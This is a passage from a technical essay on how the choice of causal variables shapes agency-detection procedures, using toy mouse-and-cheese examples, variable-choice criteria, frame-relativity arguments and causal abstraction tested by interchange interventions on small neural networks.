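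An analyst can instead treat the language model's context (the text and observations it has accumulated so far) as part of the mechanism. The context then determines a rule for how the model moves in each new situation, and that rule changes when gravity does. The policy that sees the cheese is a borderline case. It follows one unchanging rule, "go to the cheese", if the analyst records where the cheese is in each episode, but if the analyst records only how often the cheese is on each side, the policy goes right more often when the cheese is more often on the right.

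*Zeva* (2026) describes a robot that adapts through its context, with its parameters fixed while it works. After each interaction, the system records what the robot saw, what it did and how the scene changed, and the robot's later actions depend on these records. The paper contrasts this with updating a robot's policy through reinforcement learning, which it describes as too slow to change the policy between one attempt and the next. If an analyst treats the context as an ordinary input, only a robot whose weights change can have a policy that adapts, even if a robot with fixed weights corrects the same mistake for the same reason. This is a poor choice of variables for predicting whether a robot will find its way around a new obstacle.

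*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that an AI system can receive information in context or through training. It models an AI weather reporter whose policy turns a report and a question into an answer. Suppose a rain gauge starts to read too high. If the report mentions the fault, the answer changes but the policy does not. If the developers instead convey the fault by fine-tuning the system on corrected data, the policy changes.

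Confusing mechanisms with object-level variables can misrepresent what a system knows when it acts. Langlois and Everitt (2021) modelled agents whose actions a human can override. They drew the agent's decision rule as an object-level variable with an arrow from the override, which could suggest that the agent sees the override before acting. Kenton and colleagues instead put the arrow between two mechanisms, so that it means the agent has adapted its rule to the way overrides work, while each decision depends only on the current state. But Leventov objected that Kenton and colleagues' recommender example treats a model of the user as an object-level variable, when he thinks it is clearly a mechanism.

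### The informed mouse network

The informed mouse network, a very small frozen network with two yes-or-no inputs, can illustrate both choices. The ice reading is "yes" if p, the probability that the mouse moves as chosen, is above one half. The cheese reading is "yes" if q, the probability that the cheese is on the right, is above one half. The network goes right if the readings match and left if they differ. When the readings are accurate, this is always a best choice for the mouse.

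If the analyst treats the readings as observations, the state of the ice and the usual side of the cheese vary between episodes and join D, X and U as object-level variables. They cannot remain mechanisms, because each reading would then depend on two mechanisms, its own and the one it reports, and Algorithm 1 would return an error. The decision rule D̃ is "go right if the readings match", and it stays the same however often the ice is slippery. If an experimenter altered the floor so that a "yes" on the ice reading meant that the mouse usually slips, the network would follow the same rule and go the wrong way. No arrow enters D̃, so the procedure finds no agent.

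Now suppose the experimenter uses the readings to tell the network that a mechanism has changed. Updating them is then part of changing the ice or the cheese, and they no longer appear in the model. The decision rule is just "right" or "left", and it changes with both p and q, so Algorithm 1 draws the same two arrows into D̃ as it does for a mouse that learns.

Both models follow the advice to use only variables that one can measure and set. If the readings are observations, the experimenter can set the decision rule by loading different weights. If the readings are information about mechanisms, the experimenter can set the decision rule by forcing the network's output to one side throughout the experiment.

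### Does the network respond for a reason?

For D to count as a decision, at least one arrow into D̃ must be terminal. This requires, among other things, that the response stop when the choice no longer has any effect.

The informed network's response to the cheese fails this condition. If a coin toss decides the mouse's position, half the time the mouse ends up where the network chose, so p is exactly one half and the ice reading is "no". The network then goes left when the cheese is usually on the right, and right when it is usually on the left. Its choice makes no difference, but none of its inputs can show this, so it keeps responding to q. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ is therefore not terminal, so U does not count as a utility.

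The response to the ice is stranger, because it continues even when position no longer affects the cheese. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery and the mouse wins half the time, so that q is one half and the cheese reading is "no". The network then goes left when p is 0.75 and right when p is 0.25, which puts the mouse on the left square three times in four in both cases. The response stops on floors where the choice doesn't affect the mouse's position, provided that the ice reading is "no" for all of them. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ is therefore terminal, and the procedure finds an agent whose utility depends on its position and not on cheese.

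An additional input can correct both results, but only if it carries the right information. Suppose it indicates whether the choice affects the mouse's position, and the network goes right by default when the choice has no effect. The network then stops responding to the cheese when a coin decides the position, so U counts as a utility. But the choice still affects the position during the lottery, so the network keeps responding to the ice, and X also counts as a utility.

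The input should instead indicate whether the choice affects the chance of getting cheese. The network then uses its default both when a coin flip determines the position and when a lottery determines whether it gets the cheese. Only the arrow from Ũ is terminal, and the variables are classified as they were for the mouse, with D as the decision, U as the utility and X as a chance variable.

| Conditions | Two readings only | Extra input about position | Extra input about cheese |
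|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | right | right | right |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | left | left | left |
| Coin decides position, q = 0.9 | left | right | right |
| Coin decides position, q = 0.1 | right | right | right |
| Lottery decides cheese, p = 0.75 | left | left | right |
| Lottery decides cheese, p = 0.25 | right | right | right |

The default works like the fixed order for breaking ties in the correctness theorem.

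The network may deserve only part of the credit for passing, because whoever supplies the extra input has already worked out whether the choice matters, which is a large part of the problem. An analyst might reasonably include the source of that input in the system and attribute the adaptation to the network and the source together.

### Learning from an earlier round

A network can also get this information from its own experience. The bandit derivation by Kenton and colleagues still works when the network's weights are frozen, if the network remembers one round on the ice.

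Suppose the network chooses a side at random in the first round. In the second round, its input is its first choice and whether it got the cheese. It repeats that choice if it got the cheese and switches if it didn't. The rule for the second round, D̃², therefore depends on the first round's choice, D¹, and result, U¹.

The derivation removes the first round's events from the model by averaging over them. If w_R and w_L are the chances of winning by going right and left,

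P(right in round 2) = ½ w_R + ½ (1 − w_L) = ½ + ½ (w_R − w_L).

When p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, the chances of winning are 0.70 and 0.30, so the network goes right in the second round with probability 0.70. When q is 0.1, that probability falls to 0.30. The averaging replaces the path through the first-round result (Ũ¹ → U¹ → D̃²) with a direct arrow, Ũ¹ → D̃².

Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives a mouse model with an arrow from Ũ to D̃.

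This network passes the terminal-edge test without receiving any input about whether its choice matters. If the choice has no effect on where the network ends up on the floor, w_R equals w_L, and the network chooses right with probability one half regardless of where the cheese tends to be. It also chooses right with probability one half if a lottery determines whether it gets the cheese, regardless of the state of the ice. So only the arrow from the cheese is terminal, even though the weights never change.

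The first choice has to be random because a network that always tried the same direction first could not learn that both directions are equally good. If it always went right in the first round, it would go right again with probability w_R. On a floor that always moves the mouse to the right, w_R equals q, so the network would respond to the cheese even though its choice had no effect.

### Models of what learning settles on

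*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt helped to supervise, extends the bandit derivation to longer learning processes and proposes a stricter rule for what counts as learning a policy. The thesis represents learning with "update edges", which run from object-level variables to mechanisms. The analyst may draw an update edge only if the object-level variable continues to influence the mechanism at every later time step. An influence that lasts only one step counts as an ordinary influence on the decision.

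By this rule, the readings of the informed mouse network are observations. The previous result in the network that repeats winning choices is also an observation, because each result affects only the next choice. A context that keeps and uses every past result would more plausibly count as part of the mechanism.

One of the thesis's examples is a learner whose policy can stop changing. It sees a variable A, takes an action B and receives a reward C, each of which is 0 or 1. For each value of A, the learner's probability of choosing B = 1 starts at one half. A reward makes the latest action 0.05 more likely the next time A has the same value, and no reward makes it 0.05 less likely. Once a probability reaches 0 or 1, it stays there. A number r determines how the reward depends on the action. If r is above 0.25, the learner settles on choosing the opposite of A, and if r is below 0.25, it settles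 on copying A (ignoring a small chance that it settles on a worse rule).

Ånestrand introduces a temporally abstracted model to describe the outcome, leaving out the learning steps and showing what the process can settle on. In this example, the model has an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the learner's rule. The arrow means that the learner would have settled on a different rule if r had been different from the start, just as a network would have learned a different function in a different training environment. Changing r after both probabilities have reached 0 or 1 would not change the rule.

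A temporally abstracted model must meet three conditions. The distribution over object-level values must be stationary, meaning that each combination of values is as likely after another time step as it was before. The mechanisms that changed during learning must have stopped changing. Finally, the object-level variables must depend on one another in the same way at every step, apart from one additional variable that can stand in for the missing past.

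Meeting these conditions does not make something an agent. A mechanism can settle on a value that does not optimise anything, and Ånestrand advises against calling the corresponding variable a decision in that case. Ånestrand also argues that the speed of adaptation matters. Something that never adapts is not an agent, but a person who constantly and drastically changes their mind may be easier to model as part of the environment. The definition requires a mechanism to stop changing completely, which avoids setting an arbitrary limit on how much it may vary, but Ånestrand expects the model to remain useful when changes are small.

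The conditions are a better fit for a network that has finished training than for one that keeps learning in context. The thesis discusses a similar problem with human memory. If memory is an object-level variable, a person's policy may change very slowly, because they use their memory in roughly the same way each time. But they keep accumulating knowledge, so their memory has no stationary distribution. A language model with a growing context seems to have the same problem, because its weights use the context in a fixed way but the context has no stationary distribution.

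The choice between object-level and mechanism variables can also change how many agents there are. Ånestrand considers a system of two learners, where learning updates each learner's mechanism. If the analyst makes one learner's mechanism an object-level variable, the model may include outcomes in which only the other learner settles. In those outcomes the system has one agent, and the learner that keeps changing is better treated as part of the agent's environment. Finding every outcome that contains agents would therefore require considering every way of dividing the variables into object-level and mechanism variables.

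## What makes one choice of variables better than another

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* accepts whatever variables the analyst supplies, including bad ones. To help with the choice, Kenton and colleagues offer some general advice, which an analyst can follow without looking inside the system:

- The variables should stand for things the analyst is concerned with, either because an agent might use them to influence the world or because they are valuable in themselves.
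- It should be clear how to measure and set every variable, and every mechanism too.
- A variable's values should be exhaustive (they cover every possible outcome) and exclusive (no two can occur together).
- The variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

Their examples of relevant variables are the content that a recommender selects and the preferences of its users. In the mouse example, relevance excludes a model that contains only the mouse's choice, because it includes no outcome the mouse could value. But relevance is hard to apply, because to pick the variables the analyst needs a fairly good guess at what the system values, which is what the procedure is supposed to find out. The model with just the mouse's choice and position, in which the mouse seems to want to be on the right, looks complete to an analyst who hasn't considered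 that the mouse might want cheese.

### Interventions with more than one meaning

The advice about setting variables rules out more than it seems to. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in which total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
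|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

If a doctor sets total cholesterol to medium, the risk of heart disease might be 0.8 or 0.1, depending on which kind of cholesterol the treatment changes. Observing the population does not help much, because it mixes the two groups. With the proportions that Spirtes and Scheines assume, about 61% of people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease. A randomised trial of one drug would give a single number and would not show that another drug could have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the whole range, averaging over prior beliefs about the underlying variables, or answering "can't tell".

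An ambiguous variable can also lead to wrong arrows in a causal graph. In the same example, HDL affects a second disease and LDL a third. Suppose researchers record total cholesterol and the diseases, but not the two kinds of cholesterol. If they assume that every manipulation is unambiguous and apply a standard method for inferring causes from such data, they will conclude that total cholesterol has no effect on the second disease. Yet raising total cholesterol by raising HDL increases the rate of that disease from 0.2 to 0.9. Casini and colleagues (2021) use a similar case to try to detect ill-defined variables from the data, without presupposing which variables are suitable.

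The variable for whether the mouse has left the middle square has the same problem as total cholesterol. An experimenter who sets it to "yes" can put the mouse on the right, where it finds cheese with probability 0.9, or on the left, where the probability is 0.1. The variable hides the mouse's agency because it merges these two outcomes, and the difference between them is the reason for the mouse's choice.

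Not all merging is harmful. Spirtes and Scheines also describe a case in which both mixtures of medium cholesterol carry a risk of 0.3, so it does not matter how the doctor reaches the medium level. In general, merging two values x₁ and x₂ of a variable X leaves its effect on Y well defined if

P(Y | do(X = x₁)) = P(Y | do(X = x₂)).

An analyst can, by this test, ignore which paw the mouse moves first when it goes right, because that doesn't change its chance of getting the cheese.

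The result of the test depends on which effect is being studied, however. When both mixtures carry a heart disease risk of 0.3, they still give different rates of the second disease. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, accounts for this in a definition. An intervention on X is well defined for a study of Y if ideal interventions on X would have a sufficiently definite effect on Y, and if researchers can identify that effect from the intervention they have. An ideal intervention changes X without affecting Y by any other route. Researchers must be able to conceive of such an intervention, but they need not be able to perform it. For example, nobody can double the distance to the moon, but Newtonian mechanics still gives the effect this would have on the tides. Dong considers variable choice highly pragmatic and doubts that anyone will find a rigorous recipe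 for it.

Agency tests make the requirement stricter because they change mechanisms. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the left and right squares are equally good, and the merged variable "has left the middle square" passes the test above. It fails if the experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on one side. A merged variable is therefore safe for an agency test only if the merged values have the same effects under every setting of the mechanisms the experimenter intends to try.

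### Missing values and overlapping variables

*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) shows how badly chosen values for a variable can give the wrong answer about which event caused another in a particular case. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. An analyst might use one variable for whose rock hit, with the values "Suzy's" and "Billy's". These values are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, because both rocks might hit or neither might. In this model, the bottle's breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw in any circumstance. With a separate variable for each rock, the model correctly identifies her throw as the cause.

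A similar mistake can hide an agent. Suppose the mouse learns to stay in the middle whenever the floor shocks it. If the analyst records only "left" and "right" and discards episodes in which the mouse doesn't move, the remaining data may show no response. Which values a variable needs also depends on the other variables. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a stuck door opens only if someone pushes it hard. A yes-or-no variable for a hard push is enough to explain whether the door opens, but if any push sets off a burglar alarm, the variable needs a third value for a gentle push.

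Variables must be logically independent because an experimenter has to be able to set them in any combination. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" are not independent, since she cannot say hello loudly without saying hello. In the mouse example, it would be an easy mistake to include the mouse's choice, its position and whether it slipped. If the experimenter sets the position to the right and rules out a slip, the mouse must have chosen right. Its position would then seem to cause its earlier choice.

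Variables can satisfy these formal requirements and still produce a misleading model. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who goes camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he starts a fire. With one variable for whether there is ever a fire, the equations contradict each other, because he camps exactly when there is no fire and there is a fire exactly when he camps. With three values (no fire, a May fire and a June fire), the equations have a solution, but they imply that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month. Using separate variables for May and June fires solves the problem. By Halpern and Hitchcock's standard, a choice of variables is bad if it leads to equations that are inaccurate, misleading or incomplete about observations and interventions.

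### A world described by map squares

So far, someone has identified the mouse and its decision in advance. In a simulated world, an analyst might instead start with the simulator's record of what each map square contains at each moment. The mouse moves between squares, so no single variable in this record represents it, and none represents its decision.

The procedure does badly with these variables. A square's mechanism is the rule that determines what it will contain next, given what it and its neighbours contain now. If someone moves the cheese to the east and the mouse learns to walk east, this rule changes for every square the mouse can enter, so the procedure might label most of the map as decisions. The procedure might also be impossible to run, because it requires the experimenter to fix the other squares' rules while testing one. If there is only one mouse, the rule for an eastern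 square can't put it there for certain while the rule for a western square puts it in the west for certain. The map squares are easy to measure and have exhaustive, exclusive values, but they aren't logically independent.

Better variables are functions of the basic ones. The mouse's location is the number of the square that contains it, and its choice is the direction from one location to the next. To set the location, an experimenter has to change two squares together, removing the mouse from one and putting it in another.

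This reply to the objection creates a new problem, because there are so many functions. If each of three squares may or may not contain a mouse, there are eight possible states. Each way of sorting those states into "yes" and "no" is a possible variable, so there are 2⁸ = 256 variables, only a few of which anyone would want. The test for safe merging removes many of them. For example, a variable that is "yes" when the mouse is in either outer square is ambiguous whenever one side has more cheese. But the analyst still has to think of the good functions before testing them, and a neural network has far more than three basic variables.

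### Several acceptable answers

Applied to the mouse, the four criteria give the following results. "Cheese" means whether the mouse gets the cheese.

| Variables in the model | Criterion it fails | What the procedure finds |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, cheese | none | an agent that wants cheese |
| Choice, slip, cheese | none | an agent that wants cheese |
| Position, cheese | none | an agent that wants cheese |
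| Choice, position | relevance, if the analyst knows about the cheese | an agent that wants to be on the right |
| Choice | relevance | no agent |
| Off the middle square, cheese | clear ways to set each variable | no agent |
| Choice, position, slip, cheese | logical independence | the experiments are impossible |

The criteria exclude both models that miss the agent. Several models remain, and in this example they all contain one agent, which wants cheese. But the detailed and coarse models of the actor-critic system both meet the criteria, and one has two agents while the other has one. Both models of the informed mouse network also meet the criteria, and only one contains an agent.

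Sometimes the surviving models contain the same information. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, discusses a result by Peter Spirtes that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well, with a translation between them. Eberhardt extends the result to linear models in general and examines whether the ability to intervene, or a preference for simplicity, could select one set. In the mouse example, anyone who knows the mouse's choice can work out whether it slipped from its position, or its position from whether it slipped. In one model, the choice affects the position, which affects the cheese. In the other, the choice and the slip both affect the cheese, and neither affects the other. Both models have two arrows, so counting arrows does not favour either. An experimenter who can lift the mouse can also intervene on either variable, by setting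 the position directly or by producing a "slip" by lifting the mouse to the side it did not choose.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest another test: keep adding variables and see whether the answer stops changing. They propose it for claims about what caused an event, where a lawyer could reasonably attack a model whose verdict changes with every addition. The same test can be applied to agency. In the mouse example, adding the cheese to a model of the mouse's choice and position changes the variable identified as the utility from position to cheese. Adding the mouse's hunger might change it again, if the mouse wants cheese only to stop being hungry. All three models have one agent, with the mouse's choice as its decision, so the analyst can be more confident of those two results than of any particular description of the goal.

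Philosophers of science face the same problem when they ask how detailed a causal explanation should be. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that James Woodward's intervention-based account of explanation lacks effective constraints on variables, and that it either favours too much detail or recommends explanations so general that they are "virtually vacuous". In the mouse example, a vacuous variable would be one that is "yes" in all circumstances that make the mouse go right and "no" in all others. It predicts the choice perfectly but explains nothing, because the analyst could not have defined it without already knowing what the mouse would do.

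Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, justifies variables more practically, by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. Those limits give a biologist with an overhead camera a good reason to model the mouse's position instead of its choice. They are not evidence that the mouse chooses its position directly, or that the camera records what the mouse wants.

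### The argument that agency depends on a frame

If several models can pass every reasonable test, there may be no fact about which of them is right. Abel and colleagues defend a view of this kind. Their reference frame consists of four commitments, one for each condition they think a system must meet to be an agent, and is broader than a list of variables. They illustrate these commitments with a thermostat.

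An observer first has to draw a boundary around the system. The thermostat could be just the sensor and switch, or it could include the heater. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They also cite Nan Jiang's result that important properties of a learning system, such as which policy is optimal, depend on where the boundary is. They concede that this condition may seem different from the others, because someone who draws a new boundary is arguably asking about a new system, so they do not rest their argument on it alone.

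The system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this condition, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. For less obvious cases, Abel and colleagues rely on the causal definition, but its result can change with the choice of variables. The result for the thermostat changes if one set of variables includes its designers, but the two sets then describe different systems. The informed mouse network is a better example because both of its models describe the same weights, inputs and ice.

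An observer also has to commit to a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as preferring simple goals or attributing goals only where doing so is useful. Without one, any system can be described as having a goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which an observer could say is its goal. An observer could also say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, any behaviour is optimal if every outcome is worth zero.

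Abel and colleagues' remaining condition is that the system adapts. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so its output adapts to the temperature. But it always follows the same rule, so the rule itself does not adapt to anything. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system adapts to something, and that the real question is what it adapts to.

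Abel and colleagues expect their conclusion, that agency is relative to a frame, to hold under other definitions of agency too.

### From relative to arbitrary

Most of this argument is persuasive as an argument for relativity. But Abel and colleagues also call the commitments arbitrary, which could mean either that the system alone does not determine the choice or that there are no good reasons to prefer one choice to another. Their examples support the first, weaker claim.

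Halpern and Hitchcock say that the choice of variables in a causal model is partly subjective, but that once the modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. Similarly, an observer can choose the frame of reference for a velocity, but not the velocity in that frame. Someone who walks at 5 km/h towards the front of a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground.

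The word "arbitrary" suits agency less well than it suits velocity. A simple formula converts a velocity from the train's frame to the ground's and back, so neither frame leaves anything out. Some sets of variables, however, contain more information than others. An analyst who models the mouse's choice, its position and the cheese can work out what a model without the cheese would show, but an analyst who starts without the cheese cannot work out the full model. Some sets also fail to give interventions a definite effect, a problem that does not arise when choosing a frame for velocity.

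Zadeh's remark is also much weaker once someone answers his question. "The thermostat adapts" is incomplete, but "the thermostat's output adapts to the temperature at its sensor" is testable. "The thermostat's rule adapts to what the heater does" is also testable, and it is false for an ordinary thermostat.

Interventions can also distinguish between many of the proposed goals. Abel and colleagues say that behaviour underdetermines reward "without intervention". Suppose a technician changes the heating system so that a setting of 20 degrees produces a room at 15. The broken thermostat still outputs 20, which is a reason not to say that it is trying to make the room 20 degrees. Or suppose someone puts a lamp next to the sensor of a working thermostat. The heater stays off while the room gets cold. A model in which the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor predicts this, but one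 in which it controls the room's temperature does not. If the analyst includes the owner in the system, the prediction changes, because the owner will eventually feel cold and move the lamp. Each system boundary leads to a different question, and for each question some variables predict the results of interventions better than others.

This fits Abel and colleagues' suggestion to choose frames by their predictive power, but it doesn't resolve the hard cases, where two frames predict equally well and lead to different conclusions about agency, as the two models of the informed mouse network do.

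Some researchers want to find agency in the system itself. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) starts from a 2009 definition of agency that Abel and colleagues also use. In its account, agents determine their own actions through agent-specific laws that operate at a coarse-grained level. The paper considers this a more promising explanation of agency than Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires. But somebody still has to identify the coarse-grained level at which the laws hold, so the proposal does not avoid the problem of choosing variables.

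Another way to avoid depending on a particular frame is to consider all frames at once. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) recounts that Woodward originally defined causes relative to a set of variables, but later changed his most general notion so that X is a cause of Y if at least one suitable set of variables shows that it is. The paper defends the relative version. Under a similar rule for agency, a system would contain an agent if the procedure finds one using at least one set of variables that meets the criteria. The mouse and the informed mouse network would then both be agents without qualification. But the mouse's choice and its position would both be decisions, because each is a decision in some acceptable model. An engineer who wants to know what a system is choosing, and for what purpose, would still need a reason to prefer one model.

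## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Whereas an experimenter can record and stimulate only some of the cells in a mouse's brain, one who studies a neural network can record every activation and set any of them to any value. The experimenter can therefore also test whether a proposed variable corresponds to something the network computes between its input and its output. Researchers look for a relation called causal abstraction, and usually test for it with interchange interventions, which copy some of a network's activations from one run into another.

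### Two networks that make the same choices

The informed mouse network receives two readings, P for ice and Q for cheese, each of which is 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". It goes right if the readings match and left if they differ. At least two different hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) can produce this behaviour.

Network 1 copies P into one hidden unit and Q into another, and later units check whether the copies are equal. Network 2 has one hidden unit for "both" and one for "neither":

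both = max(0, P + Q − 1)

neither = max(0, 1 − P − Q)

Network 2 adds these two activations together and goes right if the total is above one half.

| P (ice) | Q (cheese) | Network 1's hidden units | Network 2's hidden units (both, neither) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | left |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | left |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | right |

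No experiment on the ice, the cheese or the readings can distinguish these networks, so for any given set of outside variables the procedure in *Discovering Agents* gives the same result for both. Internally, Network 1 has a separate unit for the cheese reading, but Network 2's hidden layer has the same activations for "ice yes, cheese no" as for "ice no, cheese yes", so nobody could work out the cheese reading from that layer alone.

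### Two routes to the same state

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, ask when a coarse (high-level) causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed (low-level) one. For a neural network, the low-level model has a variable for every activation. The high-level model might have only an ice reading, a cheese reading and a choice. A function τ (tau) converts each complete low-level state into a high-level state, and a function ω (omega) converts low-level interventions into high-level ones.

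An analyst can then get from a low-level intervention to a high-level state in two ways:

- make the intervention in the low-level model, let the model run, and summarise the resulting state with τ;
- translate the intervention with ω, make the translated intervention in the high-level model, and let that model run.

The high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one only if both routes lead to the same state for every intervention under consideration. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, adapt the theory to neural networks and write the condition as

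τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

L_i is the low-level model after intervention i, H_ω(i) is the high-level model after the matching intervention, and "Solve" means computing the values of all the variables from the equations.

Network 1 meets this condition. Suppose both readings are "yes" and someone sets the second hidden unit to 0. The network goes left, and the summary of its state is "ice yes, cheese no, left". Setting the cheese to "no" in the high-level model while leaving the ice at "yes" also gives "left".

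Total cholesterol fails because a high-level model must assign one risk of heart disease to "medium", but the two mixtures of HDL and LDL have different risks. Causal abstraction therefore extends the earlier test for merging two values of a variable to whole models.

The condition alone does not require any simplification. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any part of a network counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

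Beckers and Halpern's definition tightens one that Paul Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017. The earlier definition is too permissive because it lets the modeller choose ω freely. For example, one room might have two lamps with separate switches, and another might have two lamps where the second always copies the first. If a modeller paired "set both lamps alike" in one room with "set the first lamp" in the other, and considered no other interventions, the two routes would always agree and each room would count as an abstraction of the other. Beckers and Halpern give an example of this form and conclude that ω should follow from τ. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if summarising the states it leaves possible gives exactly the states that the high-level intervention leaves possible. They also require τ to reach every high-level state, so that each one has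 a low-level counterpart.

In their voting example, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model records only the number of "yes" votes in each group. Making a whole group vote "yes" fixes its total at 33 and constrains nothing else, so it corresponds to setting that total. Making one person vote "yes" only rules out a total of zero for that person's group, so it has no high-level counterpart and the definition does not test it.

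A strong abstraction must also give every high-level intervention a low-level counterpart, which is again the requirement of logical independence. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, where the high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. Setting one count therefore restricts the values the other can take, so the model is not a strong abstraction.

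A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own, non-overlapping group of low-level variables. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most useful kind in practice and conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive if it meets a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture can hold only if its conditions exclude them.

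### Dropping units, merging units and merging values

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any assignment of neurons to high-level variables is a combination of three operations. Marginalisation drops variables and connects their causes directly to their effects, as when an analyst leaves the blueprint out of the thermometer model. A variable merge combines several variables into one, with a value for each combination of the old values. A value merge then treats some of those values as the same.

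They illustrate the operations with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden units are

- y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y₃ = x₁ + x₂

and its output is ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). If the inputs are 5 and 3, the hidden units are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. To simplify this network, an analyst can drop y₃, merge y₁ and y₂ into a pair, and then merge all the possible pairs into two values, "the first number is at least as large" and "the second is larger". What remains is a simple algorithm that compares the numbers and outputs the winner.

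Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network, but the last step seems to break the condition. If the inputs stay at 5 and 3 but y₁ and y₂ are set to 0 and 2, the values they would have for inputs 3 and 5, the network still outputs ½(0 + 2 + 8) = 5. The algorithm outputs 3, because its comparison now has the value "the second is larger". The network uses the size of the difference between the numbers, which the value merge discards. The algorithm describes the network correctly only if nobody intervenes on the comparison.

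The same operations do work on the main example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, a network they built by hand for the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects in two pairs, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results are the same. The informed mouse network does this last step with its readings. In the hand-built network, four units of the first hidden layer encode the difference between the objects in the first pair, and the other four do the same for the second pair. An analyst can merge each group of four into one variable, reduce its values to "same" and "different", and drop the later hidden layers. Merging the values is safe here because the answer depends only on whether each difference is zero. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs,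 and they supply code to check that the network and the algorithm agree under every swap of these groups between inputs.

### Swapping activations between runs

Those swaps are interchange interventions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) brought Beckers and Halpern's definitions to neural networks, and swaps of this kind have since become the standard way to test them. To test the hypothesis that a certain hidden unit carries the cheese reading, an experimenter takes these steps:

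1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the unit's activation.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but replace the unit's activation with the recorded one before the later layers use it.
3. Note which way the network goes.
4. In the high-level model, keep the ice reading from the base, take the cheese reading from the source, and work out the choice.
5. Compare the two choices.

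Swapping is easier to interpret than setting the unit to an arbitrary number, because an activation copied from a source run can stand for the cheese reading in that run. An arbitrary activation of 0.4 has no obvious meaning in terms of cheese. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues assign meanings to activations in this way. They note that if two inputs produce the same activations but require different high-level values, the assignment fails and the abstraction does not hold.

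Perfect agreement is rare in networks trained on complicated tasks, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (base–source pairs where the network's output matches the prediction) ÷ (all base–source pairs tested)

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes interchange intervention accuracy as a graded measure of how faithful an interpretation is. If every base input is paired only with itself, the swap changes nothing, and the score is the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the high-level model agree.

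The two mouse networks each have only four possible inputs, so we can test all 16 pairs of base and source. After each swap, the predicted choice is "right" if the base's ice reading matches the source's cheese reading. The table gives five of the pairs, with inputs written as (ice, cheese), and the totals for all 16.

| Base | Source | Predicted | Network 1, Q unit swapped | Network 2, "both" unit swapped | Network 2, "neither" unit swapped | Network 2, whole layer swapped |
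|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | left | left | left | right | left |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | right | right | right | left | right |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | right | right | left | left | left |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | right | right | left | right | right |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | left | left | right | left | right |
| **Correct out of 16** | | | **16** | **9** | **9** | **8** |

Network 1 behaves as predicted every time. The analyst's separate variables for the ice and the cheese describe quantities that the network also keeps separate.

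Network 2's scores of 9 and 8 are little or no better than the 8 an experimenter would get by swapping nothing. In half of the pairs, the base and the source have the same cheese reading, so the predicted choice is the network's ordinary choice. The other eight pairs are informative because the swap should reverse the choice. Network 1 gets all eight right, while network 2 gets three right when the experimenter swaps either unit alone. Swapping the whole layer makes network 2 copy the source's choice, which agrees with the prediction whenever the two ice readings are the same.

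### Directions instead of neurons

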